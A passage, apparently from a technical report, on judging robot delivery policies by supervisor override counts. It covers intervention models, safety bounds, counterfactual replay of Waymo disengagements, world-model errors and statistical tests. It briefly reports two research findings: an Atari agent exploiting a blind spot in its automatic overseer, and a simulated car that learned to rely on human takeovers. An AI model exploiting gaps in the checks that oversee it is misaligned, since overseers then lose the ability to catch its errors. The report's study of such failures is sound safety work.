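These interviews can't supply a false-alarm rate, because the drivers volunteered through online Tesla communities and their answers don't show what share of takeovers was unnecessary. They do show that safe but unnatural driving can prompt takeovers, and these would count against a hesitant policy. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) offers an explanation. Supervisors judge safety by mentally simulating what the robot will do next, and they see danger where there is none if the simulation is wrong. The researchers reduced false alarms by making the robot keep to states that its supervisor would also consider safe. So two policies can approach danger equally often and still get different counts, because one is easier for the supervisor to predict.

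Korkmaz and Bıyık put this kind of judgement into a formula. Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. It also depends on the stakes, since a plastic jar would worry them less, and on the effort of taking over:

chance of intervening = Φ(value of the person's own action − average value of the actions they expect from the robot − c)

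Here c is the effort, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%. The full model averages this over the actions that the person might take. With invented values for the difference between the two actions, it gives:

| Situation | Difference in value | Chance if c = 1 | Chance if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
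| Glass jar | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| Plastic jar | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Nothing wrong | 0 | 16% | 2% |

Raising c from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of a false alarm from 16% to 2%, but the supervisor then misses half of the dangerous cases. A stiff brake lever or an instruction not to interfere would raise c in this way. The hospital therefore can't remove false alarms just by asking supervisors to intervene less, and both policies need the same controls.

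Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole. It predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. They acknowledge two weaknesses: the model uses only information from the current moment, and it assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Value in this model includes progress with the task as well as safety.

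The first weakness matters for a hesitant policy. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to take over when progress stalled, and the quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not they took over. On held-out data, a model based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, while a model based on the latest action identified 45%. Only 17.5% of the first model's predicted interventions were correct, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. But if stalling prompts takeovers, B's pauses at doors will cause some, and the written rule has to require supervisors to wait.

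### What the safety bounds cover

Two papers on training simulated cars under supervision prove limits on how often the supervised car can get into an unsafe state. The bound for HACO, the training method of Li and colleagues, depends on three properties of the human expert:

- ε is the largest chance, in any state, that the expert's own action is unsafe.
- κ limits missed interventions, meaning unsafe actions by the policy that the expert lets through.
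- K is the expert's tolerance, the size of the range of actions that they let through in the state where they are most permissive.

With these, the bound is

risk ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) × [ε + κ + γ × ε × K ÷ (1 − γ)]

The risk is the expected number of steps that lead into an unsafe state, with later steps counting for less. If γ is 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter, or 36 seconds for the hospital's robot. The K term accounts for actions that are safe in themselves but lead to a state where the expert may later make a mistake. The published theorem has ε² in that term, but its proof gives ε. The proof also assumes that no action has a probability density above 1, which is true when the robot chooses from a short list of actions but not always when it chooses a steering angle.

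If an expert acts unsafely once in 100,000 steps, with κ = 0.0005 and K = 1, the bound is 100 × (0.00001 + 0.0005 + 0.00099), or 0.15. Eliminating missed interventions would reduce it to 0.10. Doubling the tolerance instead would raise it to 0.25.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, had proved a similar bound for an earlier method, EGPO. The expert there is a trained policy instead of a person. It takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the learner's action is below a threshold, η:

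risk ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ) × [1 + 1 ÷ η + γ × K ÷ (1 − γ)]

This is the HACO bound with κ replaced by ε ÷ η. The expert rarely chooses unsafe actions, so few of them can have a probability above the threshold, and raising the threshold reduces that number further. A human supervisor has no adjustable threshold, so HACO needs a separate term for missed interventions.

Both bounds apply to the robot and its supervisor, whether human or program, together. Neither formula includes the learned policy's error rate, so with the same supervisor the HACO bound is identical for A, for B and for a policy that steers at random. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that discourages interventions, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the human always took over. Tested without the human, it never reached its destination. EGPO failed in the same way without the corresponding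 part. A bound of this kind can help the hospital decide whether the trial is safe enough to run, but an accident-free trial does not show that either policy could work unsupervised.

### Imperfect corrections and a human baseline

The bounds allow for an expert who makes mistakes, and *Q-OIL* measured how good people's corrections were. For each correction, the researchers estimated how long the task would take after the person's action and divided this by the time it would take after the best action, so a perfect correction scores 1. People's actions averaged 3.16 during overrides and 1.91 in ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections.

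Those figures come from eight people steering a simulated arm with a 3D mouse, and they measure speed towards the goal, so a correct move such as backing away from a staircase would score badly. Still, they show that an override does not prove the robot's action was the worse one. A clumsy correction can also leave the robot facing a new hazard, and the next override would then count against the policy. The hospital should mark any override that begins within a few seconds of a handover, so that reviewers can check whether the supervisor or the policy caused it. It should also start the video well before the takeover, because people react late. Li and colleagues warn that the policy may already be correcting itself by the time a person takes over, in which case the log would link the override to the wrong action.

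The trial would be easier to interpret with a third set of deliveries, in which a person drives the robot remotely through the same cameras while the supervisor walks behind as usual. Nine overrides in ten hours of those deliveries would suggest that A's 11.8 came more from the corridor or a nervous supervisor than from A, while a single override would clearly point to a problem with A.

For cars, such a baseline already exists. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes the 183 safety-driver interventions mentioned earlier in more detail. The remote drivers, 25 trainees in Las Vegas, needed about 2.8 overrides per ten hours. A car in city traffic is not comparable with a corridor robot, but the figure shows that competent people also need overrides. Most of the interventions were minor. In at least 104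 of them, without the override, other road users would have had to react, though not sharply, or the driver would have committed a small violation such as not stopping at a stop sign. Only two involved a significant chance of damage to the car, and none threatened serious injury.

The trainees improved quickly over their first 400 km and only slightly after that, so the hospital's baseline driver should be experienced. Even an experienced driver sees delayed video and can't feel the brakes. In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 58% described braking as a challenge. The baseline therefore represents a person using the robot's cameras and controls, who may drive worse than someone standing beside it.

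To estimate how many false alarms hesitation causes, the human driver could spend an hour imitating B's pauses and small steering corrections while keeping well clear of every hazard. Smooth driving would not measure this. One override in that hour would suggest about ten false alarms in ten hours, the number that put B behind A. But a single event is weak evidence, so the hospital would need several such hours.

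## Checking whether an override was necessary

The human baseline can suggest how many of Policy B's takeovers were false alarms, but not which ones. Counterfactual replay checks each takeover by continuing the run in a simulator as though the supervisor had not acted. The override was necessary if the simulated robot then enters a vulnerable state.

### Replaying a takeover

A replay has six steps:

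1. Restore the situation at the moment of the takeover, including the robot's position, heading, speed and acceleration, and its sensor data.
2. Run the policy onward from there, using the version that was in control. A later version may have learned from this very takeover.
3. Move everyone else as the log recorded, and check whether the simulated robot's path overlaps with theirs.
4. If it does, replace the other person's recorded movements with a model of how they would have reacted, and run the simulation again.
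5. Test for contact and for entry into a vulnerable state.
6. Grade any contact by what the robot hit, how fast and at what angle.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure, without the vulnerable-state test, for the self-driving cars of their company, Waymo. They explain step 4 with an example. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the simulated car slows down and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too.

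Schwall and colleagues tested only for contact, which is too narrow for the hospital. Suppose the supervisor takes over when the robot is 3 m from the stairs and moving at 1.5 m/s. The margin is 2.25 m, and the replay could end in three ways:

| What the policy does in the replay | Necessary by the contact test? | Necessary by the vulnerable-state test? |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 2.6 m and stops 1.85 m from the stairs | No | No |
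| Brakes at 1.2 m and stops 0.45 m from the stairs | No | Yes |
| Does not brake, and falls | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row the robot stops by itself, but only after entering the vulnerable state.

### Waymo's study of 6.1 million miles

Schwall and colleagues applied their method to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. The study also covers 65,000 miles driven without an operator between January 2019 and September 2020. It lists every contact, however slight, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

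The cars had 20 actual contacts, and 27 other disengagements led to contact in simulation. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the replay showed that the impact would have been worse without the takeover. The researchers counted those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
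|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The operators could brake for a vehicle crossing in front of them but could do little about one approaching from behind. Without replay, the record would have consisted mostly of other drivers rear-ending Waymo's cars and would have shown almost no trouble at junctions.

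The researchers expected no injury in 30 of the 47 events. The other 17 carried at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse, and eight of those were severe enough to set off an airbag. None was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In all eight airbag cases, another driver had broken a traffic rule or made another error, so a necessary override does not always mean the policy made a mistake.

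In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the replay showed no contact. But the study counts every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, whatever the reason, which is a broader definition than the one in California's regulations. The share of safety overrides that were unnecessary could therefore be much lower. Schwall and colleagues describe the safety-related share of disengagements as "only a tiny fraction" and give no figure. The replays showed 29 contacts, less than 0.1% of the total, so there were more than 29,000 disengagements. If 300 of them were for safety, about one safety override in ten prevented or softened a contact, and if only 60 were, about half did.

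Waymo's later studies mostly avoid the problem by measuring crashes in cars with no human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Over 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below human benchmarks, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. A follow-up over 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. It also gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles by December 2025. The hospital can't use this approach yet, because it wants to know whether the robot is safe before letting it work alone.

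### What a replay can get wrong

Schwall and colleagues simulated only a few seconds after each disengagement. In that time, other people can do little except brake or swerve, so their reactions are easier to model. But a short simulation misses harm that takes longer to develop. If the hospital's robot takes a wrong turn that would lead it to a staircase a minute later, a five-second simulation ends while the robot is still safely in a corridor.

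Even over a few seconds, the result of a replay depends on assumptions about other people. Waymo's model gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react and whether they are paying attention. In the head-on case, the simulated Waymo car stopped in its lane and a driver on the wrong side of the road hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that this driver was impaired or very tired and would not swerve. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some replays without contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted.

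Estimating the probability that each override was necessary could be an improvement. The hospital could run each replay 100 times with different reaction times, which would also help with a policy whose actions are partly random, such as a diffusion policy. If three overrides are necessary in 90%, 40% and 10% of their replays, the expected number of necessary overrides is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4.

Repeating the replay does not help if the simulator and the policy have the same blind spot. Suppose the robot's sensors don't detect a glass door, and the hospital builds its simulated corridor from data recorded by those sensors. The door will be missing from the simulation, so the simulated robot will drive through the space where it should be, and the override will appear unnecessary. Someone should therefore compare the simulated scene with video from a separate camera.

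### Learned world models as simulators

A policy that works from camera images needs new images as soon as the simulated robot leaves the recorded path. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after a given action, can generate them without anyone building the scene by hand. Waymo (2026) presents its world model as a way to answer "what if" questions, such as whether a car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding.

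Many world models predict too few collisions to show whether an override was necessary. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on scenes from 100 real accidents. Half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. The models most often missed a collision because the simulated car left the path it was supposed to follow, for instance by stopping. In other cases, the two vehicles moved in step so that the gap between them never closed, or the other vehicle vanished.

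The researchers blame the training data, in which dangerous situations almost always end safely, partly because safety operators resolve them. When an override succeeds, the data therefore lacks the crash that a world model would need to learn from. When the researchers trained a model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, it predicted the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also predicted a collision in 8% of similar clips that had none, compared with 2% for Vista.

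These rates would make a large difference to the hospital. Suppose its world model judged the overrides from the earlier false-alarm example and made errors as often as the driving models did:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Necessary overrides | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Judged necessary at Vista's rates | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Judged necessary at the retrained model's rates | 9.4 | 3.9 |

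With Vista's rates, the replay would classify nearly every override as unnecessary, so both policies would look safe. The retrained model's rates would give roughly the right counts and rank the two policies correctly.

World models can also fail to use evidence in the log. Suppose someone steps out of a side room a second after the supervisor stops the robot. A world model that starts at the takeover has no information about this person, so it may predict an empty corridor. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that such a prediction shows what might happen in a similar situation, not what would have happened in this one. The correct method is to infer the state of the world from the whole recording, change the robot's action, and predict the result.

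The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions and see the true outcome of each. Two world models often left out events such as a car emerging from a side street. The researchers then shifted the recorded images to the new viewpoint and had the world model fill in only what the recording did not show. This recovered much of what was missing without retraining. The method assumes that other people behave as they did in the recording, which the researchers consider reasonable for about a second.

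### World models for robot arms

World models for robot arms are also too optimistic. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper release an object too early, and ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model with extra training on the standard data predicted success for 80% of 484 failed attempts. Training on the altered runs as well reduced this to between 30% and 43%. On a physical arm, the share of failures that looked like successes fell from 90% to 33%.

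The training also raised the share of successful attempts that the model classified as failures, from 31% to 38% on the same simulated tasks. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but classified 99% of successes as failures. Anyone using a world model to judge overrides therefore needs to know both error rates. The hospital can replay uneventful deliveries to measure how often the model classifies successes as failures, and staged failures to measure how often it predicts success incorrectly.

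World models also handle small changes in a scene poorly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) selected 60 pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply between the two, then ran the same policies inside seven world models. The world models understated the difference in 95% of the comparisons. In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the world models predicted an increase. Chance does not explain the errors, because rerunning the policies in the original simulator produced almost the same differences.

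A world model can still be good at predicting success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across three policies and four tasks. Such averages can be accurate even if many individual predictions are wrong, and judging an override depends on an individual prediction. The program that scores the simulated video can also be wrong. In *RoboWorld* (2026), an automatic judge scored some videos as successes or near successes even though hardly anything moved in them.

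*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to replaying overrides on a robot arm. The system returns to a moment in a real attempt and uses a world model to try other actions from there, but the results are used to train the policy, not to judge overrides. To check the world model, the researchers replayed in it the recorded actions from eight failed attempts at pulling a block from a tower, five times each. The automatic judge correctly reported no success in any of the 40 replays, but the error in the predicted images was 1.74 times as large in the last quarter of a replay as in the first. Because these failures really happened, the check does not show whether the model would predict a failure that a supervisor had prevented.

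### Blocking and counting attempted actions

If the whole trial is simulated, the developer can count dangerous actions directly. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) did this with programs learning to play Atari games. A person watched the game in slow motion, blocked any action about to cause a "catastrophe", and substituted a safe one. After about four hours, a network trained on the person's decisions took over. The number of blocked actions shows how many catastrophes the program would otherwise have caused.

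In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. A program that had mastered the game still attempted this about once in 100 episodes. When the researchers stopped it from learning, the rate fell to about 3 in 1,000, and when they also removed the randomness from its actions, it made no attempts. This is another reason to keep a policy fixed during a count.

The method works for dangers that a last-moment correction can avoid. It also relies on the overseer's judgement of which actions are dangerous. In a simulator, the developer can easily check that judgement by copying the state and letting the blocked action go ahead in the copy to see what happens.

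Training an automatic overseer requires many examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours, because each observation took 0.8 seconds and one in 166 was a catastrophe. If only one in 100,000 had been a catastrophe, it would have taken 110 days. The hospital would need 100 hours to collect 120 safety overrides under Policy A and 300 hours under Policy B, so Policy B, the safer one, provides examples more slowly.

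### Searching for missed overrides

Replaying takeovers can't reveal the times when the supervisor should have taken over but didn't, so the hospital has to search the rest of the log for those. For the stairs, a program can flag every moment when the robot was inside its margin and still heading for the top step. For moving hazards, it can use the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed.

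The threshold has to suit the robot. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies a simulated run as a near-crash if a version of this measure falls to 0.5 or less without reaching zero. If that value is in seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 0.75 m in that time, which is exactly its braking distance. To allow for the supervisor's reaction time as well, the hospital should flag anything below 1.5 seconds.

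Reviewers can then watch the flagged moments, along with a random sample of the others in case the program has missed something. The sample alone would be too imprecise. If reviewers found one missed override in 60 randomly chosen minutes of a ten-hour trial, the best estimate for the whole trial would be ten, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 50.

Reviewers can also choose which decisions to check by training a network on the supervisor's decisions and finding where its predictions differ from them. Saunders and colleagues cleaned their data by reviewing these differences as well as whole episodes. In the game Road Runner, an early version of their automatic overseer often let the program die, because the program had found a position on the screen where the overseer failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in 20,000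 labelled frames, and after they retrained the overseer, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level.

If a missed override ended in a collision, the hospital also needs to know whether anyone could have prevented it. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewind a simulated collision by one reaction time and hand the car to a more cautious driving program. The other simulated drivers respond to the car's new movements instead of repeating their earlier ones. If the cautious program avoids the collision, they classify it as avoidable. A failure is weaker evidence that the collision was unavoidable, because a better program might still have succeeded.

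### Testing the detector with a motionless robot

A simple way to check a program that flags hazards is to run it on a robot that never moves. Such a robot can't knock anything over, so any report that it has is a false alarm. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, used this test on VLA-Arena, a public benchmark that ranks robot policies by safety as well as success. The benchmark's released software reported a fall in 87% of trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with objects from another group of tasks.

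The program compared each object's position with a stored starting position, but the stored positions had the teapots facing the wrong direction and the other objects about 7 cm too high. The program also penalised falls only when the robot completed its task, so the policies that succeeded most often received the most false penalties.

This fault reversed a ranking. On the same recorded runs, the released version of the software gave average safety costs of 6.4 for π0 and 3.9 for SmolVLA, where lower is safer. A newer version, which reported no falls in 5,720 trials with the motionless robot, gave 1.1 for π0 and 15.3 for SmolVLA. Jiang does not treat either result as a reliable safety ranking. Of the 30 entries on the public leaderboard, 26 had scores consistent with the faulty software.

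The hospital can park its robot in several places, including near the stairs, and count the alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm would also pass this test, so the hospital should drive the robot across the "staircase" marked on a level floor and check that the detector responds. The hospital should repeat both tests after every detector software update.

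## Comparing two policies from their override counts

Suppose all 12 of Policy A's safety overrides and all 4 of Policy B's were necessary. Each policy ran for ten hours, so the rates are 1.2 and 0.4 overrides per hour. If the hospital ran the same trial again, different people would walk through the corridors and both counts would probably change. Before choosing B, the hospital has to work out whether chance could have produced the gap.

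### An interval for each rate

The usual model for counts like these is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that overrides occur at a steady average rate and independently of each other, so an override at 10:00 makes another at 10:05 neither more nor less likely. If a policy needs μ overrides on average in a trial of this length, the chance of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

The standard deviation of the count is the square root of μ. A policy that needs 12 overrides on average will therefore often need 9 or 15.

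An exact 95% interval contains the averages that fit the observed count reasonably well. For A, the lower end is the average at which 12 or more overrides would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the average at which 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 10 hours | 12 | 4 |
| Rate per hour | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.62 to 2.10 | 0.11 to 1.02 |
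| Same interval as time per override | 29 to 97 minutes | 59 minutes to 9 hours |

A common shortcut calculates the interval as the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For B this gives 0.01 to 0.79 per hour, which is too low at both ends. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on testing self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock use the shortcut when they expect more than 30 events and mention the exact interval for smaller numbers.

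The overlap between the intervals for A and B doesn't settle whether the policies differ. Counts of 15 and 4 would also have overlapping intervals, but a direct test would find a significant difference between them.

### Testing 12 against 4

The direct test starts from the total of 16 overrides. If the two policies had the same true rate, each override would be as likely to fall in A's ten hours as in B's, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is

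(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 65,536 = 3.8%

B could also have come out worse, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.08, and the difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the policies had run for different lengths of time, A's share of the total hours would replace the one-half in the calculation.

The same approach gives an interval for the ratio of the rates. A had 75% of the overrides, and the exact 95% interval for its true share is 47.6% to 92.7%. Dividing each end of that interval by B's corresponding share gives a ratio between about 0.9 and 12.8. The hospital's best estimate is that A needs three times as many overrides as B, but A could need slightly fewer than B or more than twelve times as many. It would also be wrong to conclude that the policies are equally safe.

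With so few events, one reviewer's decision can change the conclusion. If the reviewers relabel one of B's overrides as precautionary, the comparison becomes 12 against 3 and the p-value falls to 0.035. The p-value rises to 0.14 if they instead find one more safety override for B.

### How long a trial has to be

Even if A's true rate is three times B's, ten hours per policy would produce a significant result only about 43% of the time. Researchers usually plan for a probability of 80%, which they call 80% power. An approximate formula gives the total number of overrides this requires:

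total overrides = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

where p is the share expected from the worse policy. For a ratio of 3, p is 0.75 and the total is 29. At 1.6 overrides per hour for the two policies combined, that takes about 18 hours each, or 180 deliveries under each policy. The exact test is slightly more demanding than the formula, with a power of about 73% at 18 hours, so 21 or 22 hours would be a safer plan.

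Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The figures below keep B's rate at 0.4 per hour.

| True ratio of A's rate to B's | Total overrides needed | Hours per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 18 |
| 2 | 69 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 194 | 194 |

The number of overrides needed to compare two policies depends only on the ratio of their override rates. Better policies therefore take longer to compare, because their overrides happen less often. If both rates fell to a tenth, the comparison would take 180 hours instead of 18.

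### No overrides, and other rare events

If the hospital tests a third policy and the supervisor never has to step in, the true override rate may still be above zero. At a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no overrides in t hours is e^(−λ × t), which is 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ t. Ten hours without an override therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 per hour, or one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 hours would take about 300 hours without an override.

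The third policy's zero overrides also would not prove that it is better than B. If two policies were equally safe and needed four overrides between them, one policy would need all four one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125. Zero overrides against A's 12 would be decisive evidence that the third policy is better than A.

Kalra and Paddock apply the same arithmetic to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for that fleet.

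Fleets have since grown. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million every quarter. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

Counting more common events reveals a difference between policies much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Safety overrides have the same advantage, since a supervisor makes many of them for each accident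 they prevent.

### Overrides that come in clusters

The Poisson model is wrong if one cause produces several overrides. A nervous supervisor may intervene all morning, visiting hours may fill the corridors, or a badly parked bed may send the robot towards the stairs on every trip. Five overrides caused by one bed are much weaker evidence about a policy than five in different places, but the coin-toss calculation gives the same result for both.

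The paired deliveries ran in random order, so the gap in overrides can be tested without assuming that overrides are independent. If the policies were equally safe, swapping the labels A and B within a pair would make no difference on average. Suppose A's 12 overrides came two at a time in six deliveries, B's 4 came in four separate deliveries, and all ten deliveries belonged to different pairs. Of the 1,024 ways to assign the labels in those ten pairs, 194 give a gap of at least 8 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.19, compared with 0.08 when every override counts as independent.

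Clusters can also extend over a whole session, because the deliveries in it share a supervisor, a day and often the same obstacles. The usual remedy is to resample sessions instead of single overrides. If the trial consisted of 20 sessions, each with five deliveries under each policy, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Draw 20 sessions at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
2. Add up A's and B's overrides in the drawn sessions and note the difference.
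3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If 7 of A's 12 overrides came from one bad session, 36% of the draws would leave that session out, and A's total in those draws would average about 5. In another 19%, the session would appear twice and A's total would average about 19. This dependence on one session makes the interval wide. The difference is more convenient here than the ratio, because some draws will contain no overrides for B, which would make the ratio infinite.

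Resampling can't make up for a lack of variety in the original sessions. If only two people supervised all 20, the interval is a poor guide to how the policies would perform with a third supervisor. Twenty sessions is also a small sample for this method, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow.

A field trial gives some idea of how well the Poisson model fits real interventions. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent a four-legged robot through forests in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to measure trees. A safety operator followed with a remote control and stepped in to prevent collisions or get the robot out of dead ends. The researchers counted commands within ten seconds of each other as one intervention, partly because operators reacted differently. Over 16 missions they recorded 67 interventions in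 10,228 seconds, an average of one every 153 seconds.

Mattamala and colleagues report that the interventions followed a Poisson distribution in both time and distance. Their mission totals are roughly consistent with a steady rate. They varied about a third more than the Poisson model predicts, but chance alone would produce that much variation about one time in six.

However, the total hides differences between places. In dense summer undergrowth near Oxford, the robot needed an intervention every 97 seconds, while three missions on a Swiss plot had only one intervention in 22 minutes. The operator also intervened often in some parts of a mission and hardly at all in others. Most interventions helped a robot that could not find a path, so these figures measure its need for help more than its safety.

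### Time to the first override

The second override in a delivery also depends partly on how the supervisor handled the first. The supervisor moves the robot, perhaps to an easier part of the corridor or to a spot where it repeats the mistake, and probably watches it more closely afterwards. Measuring the time to the first override avoids this problem, because until then only the policy has controlled the robot in that delivery.

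Most deliveries end without an override. Statisticians call such a record right-censored: the hospital knows that the robot would have run for at least six minutes before needing one, but not how much longer. These deliveries have to stay in the calculation. If the rate is steady,

mean time to first override = total time before a first override or the end of the delivery ÷ number of deliveries with an override

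Suppose A's 12 overrides occurred in 8 of its 100 deliveries, B's 4 overrides occurred in 4 deliveries, and the first override in each of these deliveries came after three minutes.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries without an override | 92 × 6 = 552 minutes | 96 × 6 = 576 minutes |
| Time before a first override in the others | 8 × 3 = 24 minutes | 4 × 3 = 12 minutes |
| Mean time to first override | 576 ÷ 8 = 72 minutes | 588 ÷ 4 = 147 minutes |
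| Mean if the hospital drops deliveries without an override | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

By this measure B is about twice as good as A, rather than three times as good, because a third of A's overrides were repeats within a delivery. Those repeats still matter, since a policy that heads for the stairs again after a correction is more dangerous than one that doesn't, so the hospital should report both measures. The last row leaves out the uneventful deliveries, which makes the two policies look equally terrible.

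The forest trial contains a milder version of this error. Mattamala and colleagues calculated the mean time and the mean distance between interventions for each mission:

mean time between interventions = total autonomous time ÷ number of autonomous stretches

mean distance between interventions = total autonomous distance ÷ number of autonomous stretches

A mission with one intervention has two stretches, one before the intervention and one after. The second stretch ends because the mission ends, but the formula counts it as if it had ended in an intervention. One Swiss mission had a single intervention in 432 seconds, and its mean was 215 seconds. For a mission with no interventions, the mean is the length of the mission, however safe the robot was.

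Three of the 16 missions had no interventions, and the researchers left them out when they plotted the distribution of times and distances between interventions. Leaving them out of the overall rate as well would make the robot look worse, reducing the time per intervention from 153 to 132 seconds and the distance from about 62 to 54 metres.

In other studies, dropping the unfinished runs would make a method look better. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. They counted how many times each robot fell during training before its performance score reached a success threshold and stayed there for a set period. Some runs never reached the threshold, so the number of falls that would have occurred before they succeeded is unknown.

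Daneshmand and colleagues treat runs that ended without reaching the bar as right-censored. They report the share of runs that succeeded alongside the number of falls, and they also calculate a lower bound that includes every run. For example, a run that ended after 900 falls without reaching the bar would have needed at least 900. To estimate uncertainty, they resample whole training runs, much as the hospital would resample sessions.

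On a four-legged robot called Ant, the proposed method reached the threshold in all ten runs, while a variant that treated the recovery controller's actions as the policy's own reached it in only two. An average over only the successful runs would have included just that variant's two best runs. None of the five outside methods reached the threshold on Ant, so they would have had no successful runs to average.

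### When to stop the trial

With a p-value of 0.08, the hospital can't validly run a few more deliveries and repeat an ordinary test, because each repeat is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If two policies are equally safe and the hospital tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the trial, it will find a false difference about 19% of the time. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) call this p-hacking even when the evaluator means well, and they confirmed in simulations that repeating an ordinary test pushes its error rate above the stated level.

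A sequential test called STEP lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of attempts. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable risk of a false result. STEP spreads that risk evenly, so with a risk of 5% and at most 200 attempts per policy, each pair can use up 0.025 percentage points. Before the trial starts, a program works out for every possible pair of running totals whether to stop in favour of one policy or continue. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the test ends without favouring either policy.

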